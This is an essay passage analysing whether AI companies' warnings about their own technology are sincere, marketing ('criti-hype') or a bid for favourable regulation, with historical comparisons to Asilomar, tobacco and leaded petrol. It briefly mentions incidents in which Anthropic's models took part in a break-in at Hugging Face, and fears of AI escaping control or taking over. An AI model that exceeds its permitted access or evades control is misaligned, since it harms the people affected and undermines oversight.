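*The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reports that everyone observed the moratorium, which lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide whether to end it. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, by Berg and his fellow organisers, recommended that most of the work go ahead, with precautions that matched the estimated risk of each experiment. It recommended delaying a few experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous germs.

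The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research in the United States, issued guidelines in July 1976 that combined physical barriers, such as airlocks, with biological ones. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the middle level of biological protection required bacteria so weak that only one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

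The fear turned out to be largely mistaken. Berg and Singer wrote that scientists had done millions of experiments in twenty years with no documented hazard to public health, and that those who had seen no risk now appeared to have been right. Containment might explain the good record of the early years, but not of the later ones, because by 1995 most of these experiments were unregulated.

Berg and Singer still thought caution had worked, since Congress passed no restrictive law and the guidelines could be loosened as people learned more. But Fredrickson (1991), who had issued the guidelines as director of the NIH, recalls half a decade of recriminations in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, with bills in Congress and attempts to have the courts forbid the research.

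### A patent during the moratorium

Some of the biologists also had money at stake. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) shows that Cohen described the cloning method to Stanford's patent office on 24 June 1974, a month before he and Boyer appeared as signatories of Berg's letter. Stanford applied for a patent that November, during the moratorium. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, and the patents eventually earned more than $250 million, according to MIT Technology Review's *Rewriting Life*.

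Cohen said that he wouldn't profit personally, and Stanford argued that it could use its licences to enforce safety rules. This was not very reassuring. In 1977 scientists at UCSF cloned a rat insulin gene with material that the NIH had not yet certified, and they kept working with the results for a time after learning that it was uncertified. Genentech avoided the strictest rules by building an artificial insulin gene, which the guidelines treated more leniently than natural DNA.

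But it doesn't follow that the warning was a sales pitch. Stanford's patent manager became interested in the method after reading a *New York Times* article about bacteria that might make insulin, and the article did not mention biological hazards. The method looked valuable because of its promise. Berg had reservations about patenting academic work, and he worried that news of the patent application would derail the safety talks.

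At an anniversary meeting in 2025, the historian Luis Campos said that people remember the 1975 Asilomar conference in three competing ways: as a model of responsible self-government, as a needless disruption of science, and as an elitist attempt to escape regulation (Cernea Clark, 2025, *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*). The third view has some support. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the conference by ruling out discussion of military uses and of genetically engineering humans. The planners also considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist who wanted to discuss who should control the research, but did not invite him. The scientists largely discussed the technical risks that they knew how to manage.

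The first version has influenced AI researchers more. In 2017 they held a conference at Asilomar to draw up principles for their own field, and Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* says the choice of location was no coincidence.

### Bill Joy and the social-media designers

In April 2000 *Wired* published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy feared that the products of genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) and robotics might copy themselves and spread beyond anyone's control. He expected human-level computing power in about thirty years, and worried that his own software might help build the machines that replaced humanity. He asked scientists to give up the most dangerous lines of research.

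Joy's case is the closest of these to an AI executive's, but Sun sold servers and software, so giving up nanotechnology would have cost it little. Hardly anyone took his advice. The US government was already expanding its nanotechnology research, and in 2005 Joy became a venture capitalist at Kleiner Perkins, the firm that had backed Genentech. Self-replicating nanomachines have not appeared. Many scientists still fear engineered germs, and Hinton now shares Joy's worry about intelligent machines.

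The social-media designers were warning about products that billions of people already used. In 2013 Tristan Harris, then at Google, circulated a slide presentation urging colleagues to respect users' attention. After leaving, he co-founded the Center for Humane Technology with Aza Raskin, who had invented infinite scroll, which keeps loading content so that a page never ends. Others, including Facebook's first president, Sean Parker, spoke up once they were rich. They wanted less addictive designs, and later regulation. The historian of technology Lee Vinsel has criticised them for believing the companies' boasts about their ability to manipulate people.

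In 2018 Apple and Google added tools that show people how long they spend on their phones, and in December 2025 Australia barred children under 16 from holding accounts on major social-media platforms. The size of the harm is still in dispute. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in their well-being. A small average effect can hide serious harm to a few people, and surveys of this kind can't establish cause.

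In 2021, Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, released internal research in which some teenage girls said that Instagram made them feel worse about their bodies. Facebook did not join its former staff in warning the public, and replied that the press had misrepresented the research.

### Industries that denied harm

In January 1954, after studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, American tobacco companies took out advertisements in more than 400 newspapers saying they believed their products were "not injurious to health". A tobacco company later wrote "Doubt is our product" in a 1969 memo explaining the strategy.

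Thomas Midgley of General Motors, who invented leaded petrol, publicly denied that it was dangerous. In 1923 he had to take time off to recover from lead poisoning. The next year, after workers at a New Jersey refinery had died from making the additive, he washed his hands in it and breathed in its fumes in front of reporters to show that it was safe. Leaded petrol for cars stayed on sale until 2021, when Algeria became the last country to stop selling it.

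Asbestos companies preferred to keep quiet about the dangers of their product. In 1935 the president of one manufacturer wrote to a lawyer at another that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". Exxon's scientists forecast global warming quite accurately from the late 1970s, but in 1997 its chief executive told an audience in Beijing that the earth was cooler than twenty years earlier. Like AI companies, Exxon had insiders who saw the danger, but its executives contradicted them in public.

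A company may deny harm because admitting it drives away customers, invites regulation and gives injured people evidence to use in court. To benefit the company, denial mainly has to delay these costs. A company that discounts future costs at 10 percent a year treats a bill due in twenty years as if it were about 15 percent as large, and the executives who chose denial may have retired by then. Diseases that take decades to develop, such as lung cancer and mesothelioma (a cancer caused by asbestos), made delay easy.

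AI executives' warnings about their own products therefore need an explanation. The executives may believe what they say, or they may gain from saying it in a way that a cigarette maker could not. But the comparison is less favourable to them than it looks, because most of the costs of such warnings come from harm that has already happened, and an extinction that hasn't occurred exposes them to no lawsuits.

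When there is a victim, AI companies can behave much more like other companies. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. The company denied in court that ChatGPT had caused his death and argued that he had misused it. OpenAI may be right about the law, but I would expect the same response from any manufacturer. Amodei's admission that Anthropic's models had caused incidents like the one at Hugging Face is more unusual, because it concerned real incidents.

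### How far the comparison goes

The atomic scientists and most of the biologists drew salaries from governments and universities. Amodei and Altman run companies whose value depends on the technology they warn about, so they have more to lose than the scientists did if people act on the warnings. They perhaps also have more to gain if the warnings only impress people.

The biologists also stopped, whereas no leading AI laboratory paused after the open letter of March 2023. Stopping was easier in 1974. Only a few laboratories could do the experiments, the ban covered a small part of their work, and the biologists knew that a conference would soon review it. When the guidelines replaced the moratorium, the NIH could enforce them by withholding grants. AI companies compete for customers and investors, and the letter asked them to halt their most important work. Individual companies have held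 back particular models, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019, but these were much smaller steps than a pause across the whole field.

The evidence behind the fears differed as well. Tobacco companies were denying harm that doctors had already measured. The Franck committee wrote five weeks before the first nuclear test, but it could rely on well-understood physics. Berg's committee had almost no data, and the danger it feared didn't materialise. People who fear losing control of AI are closer to Berg's position than to the physicists', because no established theory predicts how a much more capable system would behave. The break-in at Hugging Face gives researchers something to study, though it doesn't show that a takeover is likely.

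These four warnings and four denials are famous cases, not a random sample, and fame usually means that something dramatic followed. The four industries are on the list because they turned out to be wrong. Mobile-phone makers also denied for years that their product caused brain cancer, but few people remember that denial as a scandal, because a 2024 review commissioned by the World Health Organization found no link. Some companies don't fit either group. DuPont, the largest maker of the gases that damage the ozone layer, disputed the science for about a decade and then backed international limits in 1986.

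These eight cases show that people sometimes warn in earnest about their own inventions, since the Franck committee did so in secret, with no audience to impress. They also show that sincere, careful experts can be wrong about the danger, as Berg was. But eight chosen cases aren't enough to estimate how often builders' warnings come true, or how likely it is that Amodei is sincere.

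## The criti-hype reading: how a warning can sell the product

In February 2021 Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech published an essay called "You're Doing It Wrong". He complained about people who criticise a new technology while believing everything its sellers say about it. He called this "criti-hype" and defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype".

One of his examples was Shoshana Zuboff's book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), which argues that companies such as Google and Facebook have learned to predict and steer people's behaviour. Another was *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 film in which former employees of such companies describe apps that manipulate users without their noticing. Facebook makes its money by telling advertisers that it can influence people, so a film that makes the same claim does it no harm with advertisers. Vinsel thought that such critics accepted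 the sellers' claim that the technology changed everything, but said the change was for the worse, and rarely asked whether the technology worked as well as the sellers claimed.

*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (Sharma, 2024) uses "criti-hype" in this original sense. Some firms sell software that they say can read people's emotions, or even spot a terrorist, from a face. Sharma thinks no software can do this. A campaigner who objects only that the software is biased implies that a fairer version would work, which helps the firm.

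The critics Vinsel described had something to gain. Horning, in *The postman always rings twice*, an essay on technology criticism, notes that Vinsel blamed the funding available for studying the "speculative risks" of whatever is new. But the critics didn't own the products they criticized. Even the people in *The Social Dilemma* who had helped to build social media had mostly left the companies by then.

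### How the word came to cover builders

Yann LeCun recommended Vinsel's essay in a post on 15 February 2023. LeCun (2023) described criti-hype as work that "magnifies the imagined dangers of a new technology" and mirrors the hype of its advocates. He still applied the term to critics. It suited a builder who thought the fears were silly, because it let him treat those fears as another kind of hype.

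Both critics and builders of AI signed the pause letter of March 2023. Umbau's *Don't Believe the (Criti)-hype*, an essay from an art and design school in Karlsruhe, called the letter "criti-hype", Vinsel's term, and objected that ChatGPT was only a text generator, not a step towards general intelligence. That description fits poorly now that systems built on the same kind of model carry out long tasks on their own.

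By 2026, writers mostly applied the term "criti-hype" to AI's builders. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Richard Seymour wrote in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that an industry saying its own product could wipe out humanity was exactly what "criti-hype" meant. A month later, Jones's *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (2026), written for the British campaign group Pull the Plug, defined it as "the use of hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech". This is nearly the reverse of Vinsel's meaning, because Jones's critics are the sellers themselves, while Vinsel's were gullible outsiders who helped a seller by mistake.

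The two accusations need different evidence. To show that Zuboff made the mistake Vinsel describes, a critic has to show that she trusted a company's false claim. Builders can see for themselves what their models can do. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that staff at the big laboratories work with new models weeks before the public sees them. This makes them less likely to be gullible than an outside critic, but it also makes their claims harder for outsiders to check, so the case against them has to rest on what they gain.

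### From a warning to a sale

Jim Naureckas, of the media-criticism group FAIR, put the argument in a headline: if we can destroy the world, imagine what we can do for your hedge fund. It has three steps:

1. A builder warns that AI could cause a catastrophe, and people conclude that AI is very powerful or soon will be.
2. They infer that anything so powerful must be worth a lot.
3. Investors, customers and recruits come to the company, and the press covers it for nothing.

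An experiment could test the first step by showing a warning to some people but not others, then asking both groups what they think AI can do. The result isn't obvious, since people may discount what an interested company tells them. They would probably discount a warning less than a boast, though, because someone who calls his own product dangerous seems to be speaking against his interests. This is the marketing reading's best explanation of why a company would talk about extinction when it could promise to cure cancer. But if the public comes to regard warnings as adverts, they will persuade no better than other adverts, and Jones thinks the public is already becoming suspicious.

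The second step is weaker than it looks. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), Michael Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, jokes that an AI able to wipe out civilisation "can surely handle some work emails". But a hydrogen bomb could wipe out a city and can't do that work. Buyers want power they can direct, and Evan Hubinger admitted that Anthropic couldn't yet promise this with superintelligence. Supporting the second step would require asking buyers what they would pay for a model before and after they heard his admission.

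Other warnings sell the product much more easily. When Anthropic said in April 2026 that its model Claude Mythos was too good at finding security flaws for a general release, any bank that wanted to find its own flaws first had a reason to ask for access. An employer could read Dario Amodei's warning that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years as a rough estimate of savings. Olson, in *AI's Doomsday Hype Highlights the Dark Art of Marketing*, cites that warning as part of a shift in 2026 from talk of extinction, which she thought had become passé, to talk of lost jobs and cyberattacks. She wrote off extinction too soon, since it was back in the headlines by September. But the shift she noticed fits the marketing reading, because customers might pay for AI that can replace workers or find security flaws.

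### Who might be buying

The third step lumps together several audiences, and investors are the likeliest to respond. They are buying a share of future profits, so they can value a power that nobody can use yet. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AI becomes enormously powerful, in which case a share will be worth $500, and that otherwise it will be worth $50. The share is worth $140 to her today. A warning then persuades her that the chance is 30 percent, but also that one in ten of those powerful futures ends in a catastrophe that makes the share worthless. The share is now worth $170. With these made-up numbers, the warning lowers the value of the share only if she comes to believe that more than 30 percent of the powerful futures end that way. (This leaves out any laws or boycotts that the warning provokes.)

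The arithmetic can work, but that doesn't show that investors reason this way. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* observes that companies such as Anthropic regularly warn about AI and then take in tens of billions of dollars. The companies also kept releasing better models in between, which is a more obvious reason to invest in them. Better evidence would be what investors did on days when companies issued a warning and there was no other major news.

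Customers may respond to a different fear. The law professor Ryan Calo argued in Undark in 2023 that, whatever people fear from AI in the long run, in the short run they fear being left behind if their business or classroom doesn't use it. This avoids the problem with the second step, because a manager can worry that a competitor has the technology without thinking it is safe or even useful. Researchers could look for this fear by asking companies why they bought AI.

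Talk of extinction can also make a job sound important. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists recruitment, investment and public relations among the ways such talk benefits technology companies. Jan Leike's move from OpenAI to Anthropic partly supports this, but Coxon heard the same warnings from the inside and gave up the work. A survey of applicants, including those who turned down offers, would show which reaction is more common.

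The press coverage is the easiest part of this argument to establish. Coxon was giving interviews on the day of his post, and Fortune (2026) reported that even the singer Sheryl Crow urged her followers to take him seriously. Jones writes that companies would pay a high price for a tenth of such coverage. But most of them would want different coverage, since Coxon was attacking his former employer. A company also could not have counted on the attention. Another Fortune article (2026) reported at least five notable safety resignations or mass statements from frontier laboratories since 2023, and the earlier ones had much less effect.

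### A plan or a side effect

Critics who call the warnings marketing may mean that someone planned them to sell the product, or only that they sell it, whatever the speaker intended. These are the deliberate and functional versions of the marketing reading, and neither implies the other. A company could plan a frightening campaign that put customers off, and a frightened researcher could raise the company's share price without meaning to.

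Several critics say AI companies deliberately use the warnings as marketing. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* cites a post in which Sam Altman called the transition to superintelligence perhaps the most important, hopeful and scary project in history, and calls it part of OpenAI's marketing strategy: "The paranoia is the marketing." Bode, in *Selling You The End Of The World*, writes that AI companies trick a lazy press into repeating doomsday claims, and expects more of this as they try to justify their valuations before selling shares. The computer scientist Cal Newport calls the strategy "doom trolling" in *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop*. One of his examples is a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying weapon from *Star Wars*, which Altman posted around the release of GPT-5.

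The picture is good evidence that Altman will use menace to get attention for a product, but it doesn't show much about what he believes. People joke about things that frighten them, and he was warning about AI before OpenAI existed. To show that the warnings are deliberate marketing, we would want internal plans, or drafts in which somebody made a warning scarier because it tested well.

Timing could also help test whether companies warn in order to sell shares. If they do, they should warn most just before a sale and then go quiet. Anthropic's September warnings fit this pattern, since they came about two months before its shares began trading. But Amodei announced the training delay after trading had begun, when a company that had only wanted a good sale price had less reason to raise the subject. And Altman endorsed a slower pace on the same day he ruled out an OpenAI share sale in 2026.

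Coxon is the hardest case for this version, because Anthropic is very unlikely to have planned for an employee to resign and call it irresponsible. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI hype, thinks the forecast of extinction by 2030 is absurd, but in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) he treats Coxon's thread as useful testimony about what people at OpenAI and Anthropic are thinking. Seymour, who regards the warnings as a sales pitch, writes in Jacobin that he doesn't doubt the good faith of Coxon or Hubinger.

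The functional version can explain all of this, but it risks explaining any statement a company makes. If calling its AI safe and calling it deadly both count as advertising, the theory rules nothing out. Axios notes a similar problem for the companies, which is that almost every version of their pitch sounds suspicious to somebody. To make a definite claim, a supporter of the functional version has to argue that the warnings sell more than silence or reassurance would have.

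One person may also mean a warning sincerely while another exploits it. Big Technology's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* suggests that people may have come to fear extinction in good faith, while others with different intentions used those fears. Inside a company, a safety researcher could write an alarming paper because the result alarmed her, and a publicist could promote it because it made the model sound impressive. Her sincerity would not be evidence of the publicist's. Hubinger's post is therefore decent evidence of his own sincerity, but much weaker evidence of how Anthropic decides what to publicise.

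### "Hold me back!"

On the day the extinction-risk statement appeared in May 2023, the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff wrote that the signatories "are essentially saying 'hold me back!'". Someone who shouts this can look dangerous without having to fight. Rushkoff called it a form of bluffing, according to Popular Science, but he also told the magazine by email, "They mean well. Most of them." The two remarks are hard to reconcile, since a bluffer knows he is bluffing. Perhaps Rushkoff thought a few signatories were bluffing and the rest had gone along with them.

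The best reply is that the fear is much older than the companies. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told the ethics committee of Canada's House of Commons that it was "demonstrably false" to call the warnings a corporate PR stunt, because researchers had held these concerns for decades. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, he also granted that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to hype their products. But he thought they were mostly desperate, a few years from building something that scared them and hoping somebody would step in.

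Turing's and Wiener's warnings show that Krueger is right about the history. But a narrower version of Rushkoff's charge could still be true: some executives took up an old and sincere worry because it was useful. One way to check is to see how they respond when someone offers to restrain them. Altman's reversal on licensing looks rather like a bluff, but Amodei's decision to let outside evaluators in before anyone required it does not.

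The suspicion is older than ChatGPT. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) collects earlier claims that Elon Musk talked about AI risk to increase sales, and answers one of them by saying that he had given $10 million to keep AI beneficial two years before anyone made the charge. The gift is evidence that he was worried, but it doesn't show whether his later warnings helped his companies.

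### The truck that might kill you

Calo described the effect more bluntly than Rushkoff but was kinder about the motive. He wrote in Undark that "Doomsaying is great marketing", because a technology that could end human existence must be important, and so must the people working on it. Yet he knew many of the signatories, counted some as friends, and thought most of them were genuinely concerned. His account is therefore about how the warnings function as marketing, though it leaves open the possibility that some of this was deliberate.

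The obvious objection is that hardly any industry sells products by saying they might kill the buyer, and the critics know this. Naureckas (2026) quotes the writer Brian Phillips's remark that the head of Ford doesn't generally introduce a new pickup truck this way. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, contrasts AI companies with cigarette makers, who responded to the threat of regulation by casting doubt on the harm. The builders' defenders take the oddity of the warnings as a sign that they are sincere.

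Neither inference is safe, because trucks and cigarettes are poor comparisons. AI's ability to plan and write code makes it both useful and dangerous, whereas a truck is dangerous because of faults, such as bad brakes, that don't make it useful. Weapons are a better comparison, and arms makers do advertise how lethal their products are, but the buyer chooses the target. Some hot sauces have skulls on the label, but buyers don't expect the sauce to kill them.

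The marketing reading survives the objection for warnings about misuse and skill, such as the one about Mythos, because a customer can imagine being the one who uses that skill. A warning that nobody will be able to control the system would be a strange way to win a customer, like telling an army that a missile picks its own target, though it could still impress an investor betting on the far future.

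### People with nothing to sell

That September, the news site Zeteo published an essay by Nate Soares arguing that the threat was real, and the critic Paris Marx answered there the next day. In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, Marx (2026) argues that stories about rogue agents bring AI companies press and impress potential investors, while the greater threat is the environmental damage the companies do themselves. Marx advises caution about treating the industry as the most trustworthy source on where its technology is going.

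That is sensible advice about the industry, but many of the loudest warnings, including the essay Marx was answering, come from outside it. Soares wants nobody to build superintelligence, so he is unlikely to be trying to sell it. Geoffrey Hinton left Google before he gave most of his warnings, and Coxon quit. Campaigning may bring people like these attention, donations or book sales, but they would gain those just as well by attacking the companies.

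The functional version can cover these people, but the deliberate version can't unless a company arranged for them to speak, and nobody has produced evidence of that. Bristow and colleagues argue that well-meaning academics and campaigners can promote corporate interests by accident when they talk about existential risk. This is close to Vinsel's use of "criti-hype", since his critics also helped the seller without meaning to. Like Vinsel's charge, it requires evidence that the claims about the technology are inflated. If Hinton is right about what AI can do, he isn't spreading hype.

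### Alarm and advertising at once

Coxon anticipated the accusation, writing in his thread, "This is not a marketing stunt." Serazio replied in October that AI's risks can be real and so can the rewards of a trillion-dollar share sale. He argues that a warning can be "*both* alarmist and advertising", and that it is part of the sales pitch "intentional or not". He says AI in particular needs such a pitch because the technology costs an enormous amount, the business model is still speculative, and the investment pays off only if people use AI in nearly everything they do. To justify the investment, the product has to seem far better than reliable.

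This is the strongest form of the charge, because evidence that the builders are sincere doesn't refute it. Krueger's decades of concern and Coxon's resignation could both be genuine and still help to sell shares.

The criti-hype reading is more vulnerable on the facts about selling, and some of the evidence against it comes from Serazio himself. He studied more than seventy television adverts for AI and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. The adverts he describes promote AI for organising a book club, writing a child's fan letter or handling a eulogy. When companies pay to reach ordinary customers, they make AI sound homely, which suggests that they don't expect fear to sell subscriptions. Serazio also calls AI "deeply unpopular". Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* links that unpopularity to the warnings, and describes founders who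 told people that their product might replace them, or worse, and then seemed baffled when people believed it.

Serazio's claim can still be true of investors, who hear a different pitch from television viewers. It would then be a claim about money, and one can check it against what investors and customers did after each warning.

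## Warnings as a route to favourable regulation and as a distraction

Warnings about AI could also help companies politically. Some critics say AI companies talk about catastrophe to get rules that keep out competitors. Others say the companies do it to avoid rules, by distracting lawmakers from the harm AI already causes. Both charges could be true of the same company, which might want strict rules for models that only a few firms can afford to build and no new rules on privacy.

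### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1976 the economist Bruce Yandle took a job in Washington reviewing proposed regulations, and expected to teach the regulators some economics. In his 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists*, he recalls his surprise that companies did not always oppose costly rules, and that some feared he would get rid of them.

He explained this with the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support such laws for moral reasons. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because the laws close their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to pass the law, and the bootleggers make money from it. The two groups needn't cooperate, and the Baptists may be right about alcohol. Yandle later called the theory "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*.

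The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the "bootleggers and Baptists" idea to AI a week after the extinction-risk statement of 2023. *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) argues that the Baptists sincerely believe AI will destroy the world, while the bootleggers are executives who would make more money if the government protected a cartel of approved companies from start-ups and open-source developers. In a passage that SiliconANGLE (2023) quotes, he called the Baptists "naive ideologues" and the bootleggers "cynical operators", and said that the bootleggers tend to win. He wanted governments to let the big companies build AI as fast as they can but not protect them from competitors. Andreessen had an interest too, because his firm invests in start-ups that such a cartel would shut out.

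AI executives campaign in public for rules they would have to obey, so they aren't much like bootleggers, who keep quiet and break the law they support. They are more like London's weavers, another of Yandle's examples. In the thirteenth century, the weavers obtained a clause in Magna Carta that required all cloth in the realm to have the London dimensions. The Londoners could carry on as before, but other weavers had to change how they worked.

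### How a safety rule can hurt a small competitor

Suppose a law requires every AI developer to run tests that cost $5 million a year. That is half the revenue of a start-up that takes in $10 million, but only 0.1 percent of the revenue of a company that takes in $5 billion. A large company can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. Licences add delay, which is also worse for a start-up. A start-up with enough cash for a year uses up a quarter of it while waiting three months for permission to release its product.

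Lawmakers can avoid most of this with a threshold. If the law exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, no company pays more than 1 percent of its revenue for the tests.

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and alter the models. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for misuse and cut off a customer, but a developer that has published the weights can do neither. A law that makes developers answer for later misuse, or requires them to be able to shut a model down, could therefore stop them from publishing powerful models. Some people would want that, because nobody can recall an open model that turns out to help terrorists make a biological weapon. A rule that is hard on open models may come from a company that dislikes competition or from someone worried about terrorists.

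Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning team and once taught Sam Altman at Stanford, told the *Australian Financial Review* in October 2023 that some large technology companies were creating fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open source. Geoffrey Hinton replied on X that his own departure from Google did not fit this theory. Hinton's reply is evidence against the claim that the fear comes only from large companies. It doesn't rule out that some companies have used the fear to lobby against open source, which was Ng's more specific complaint.

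### David Sacks against Anthropic

David Sacks made the best-known version of the charge while he was the White House's adviser on AI. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, quotes him accusing Anthropic of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy". Regulatory capture is when an industry or its leading firms shape the rules to their own advantage. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a "frenzy" of state laws that he said were damaging start-ups. He was responding to a post by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Clark found the attack "perplexing" because Anthropic agreed with the administration on many subjects.

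A week later Amodei published a rebuttal that stressed what he had in common with Vice President JD Vance, and the investor Reid Hoffman also defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Amodei pointed out that the California law Anthropic had just supported was aimed at companies with revenue above $500 million, and that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers. That gives Anthropic a reason not to hurt start-ups that use its models, but the reason doesn't extend to start-ups that build competing ones.

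Sacks returned to the subject in September 2026, after Amodei called for slower development and three other company heads endorsed the idea. Sacks, who by then chaired the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, told the companies that they could slow down without anyone's permission. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also told them to stop pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel".

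He was right that a company can slow down alone, and Anthropic did so two months later when it delayed its next model. But antitrust law generally stops competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026), published nine days after the executives' statements, reports a claim that the four companies (SpaceXAI is Musk's) coordinated to slow AI development, which could harm their paying subscribers. The lawsuit may well fail, but it suggests that the companies weren't inventing the legal risk. That doesn't mean they need a broad exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for one a ruse and proposes another way to organise safety talks.

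*David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks also suggested someone had "orchestrated" Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. A company about to sell shares is very unlikely to have arranged that.

Sacks prefers product liability to an approval process. Product liability lets people sue a company whose product has injured them. Constantin points out that from 9 December 2026 the European Union will apply strict liability to software, so victims won't have to prove that the maker was careless. Liability suits small developers because they need no licence and pay only if they cause harm. It is much less suited to the risk of extinction, because no one would survive to sue. Even after a smaller catastrophe, the damages could exceed everything the company owns.

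### What the companies lobbied for

If companies warn in order to get rules, they should welcome rules when lawmakers offer them. OpenAI mostly has not.

When Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, he also said he didn't want to slow down small start-ups or open-source projects. OpenAI repeated this a few days later in a post on superintelligence, proposing to exempt models below a high level of capability from licences and audits. So his plan was not obviously an attack on small competitors, though its effect on them would have depended largely on who set the level.

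Eight days after the hearing, Altman said in London that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, the law that the EU was then negotiating. He withdrew the threat two days later. In June, *Time* magazine published a document that OpenAI had sent to European officials in 2022, in which the company argued that they should not treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk in themselves. The high-risk category brings duties such as testing, documentation and human oversight. A company that wanted costly rules to keep out competitors would have had reason not to oppose that classification.

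California offered a clearer test in 2024 with SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic harm that Musk backed and the governor vetoed. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so it would have applied directly to hardly any start-ups. OpenAI and Google opposed it, although Altman and Demis Hassabis had both signed the extinction-risk statement. So did Meta, whose leaders had not signed the statement. Anthropic first asked for amendments, including one that would have stopped the state from suing a company before any harm occurred. After legislators accepted some of its requests, it wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that it wasn't certain. OpenAI said it wanted federal rules instead, which is a reasonable position, but Congress was not close to passing any.

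In 2025 California passed a milder law, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Its main duties apply to companies that train models above the same computing threshold and have more than $500 million in revenue. Companies that train such models but have less revenue have lighter duties, and a start-up that trains only small models has none. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. OpenAI instead asked the governor to treat companies as compliant if they had already accepted similar federal or European commitments.

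The companies Yandle described feared losing the rules that protected them, and Anthropic has also defended rules that others wanted to abolish. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws. Amodei opposed the plan in the *New York Times*, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. OpenAI had asked the federal government that March for relief from state laws. Amodei's opposition fits Yandle's theory, but we would also expect it from someone who thinks AI is dangerous and doubts that Congress will act.

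The companies' political spending shows the same split. Leading the Future, a political committee that wants one national framework instead of many state laws, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, who gave his own money. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. These are early figures for the November 2026 election, but OpenAI's president was already helping to fund a campaign against the sort of state rules that Anthropic supported, although both companies had warned of extinction.

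The charge of regulatory capture fits OpenAI and Google badly, because both opposed the strongest bill proposed, but it fits Anthropic better. Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere but argues that he always asks for regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage, such as making competitors adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already uses. The London weavers also asked for regulation that gave them an advantage over their competitors.

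But the rules that Anthropic has supported don't protect it much from the competitors that matter most. Google is far richer and can pay for tests more easily. Some of Amodei's newer proposals could even help competitors. If a law stopped every company at the same level of capability until safety improved, the leader would have to wait while the others caught up. A fixed waiting period between models would instead keep the leader ahead, because every company would wait equally long. Which of these Anthropic fights for once lawmakers start to bargain would help show whether it is seeking an advantage.

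### The harm that AI does already

The charge of distraction comes mostly from people who study harm that AI has already done. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. They misclassified up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men. Gebru later helped lead Google's AI ethics team. She left in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, which she had written with the linguist Emily Bender and others. Gebru says Google fired her.

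*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gebru regards talk of extinction as a diversion by people who have invested heavily in AI companies. Bender calls it a huge distraction from harms such as discrimination, surveillance, data theft and the exploitation of workers. Ng (2023), in *Existential Risk?*, quotes her list and explains how the distraction might work. If regulators spend their time stopping AI from launching nuclear weapons, they have less time for laws on privacy, transparency and competition that would be less convenient for technology companies.

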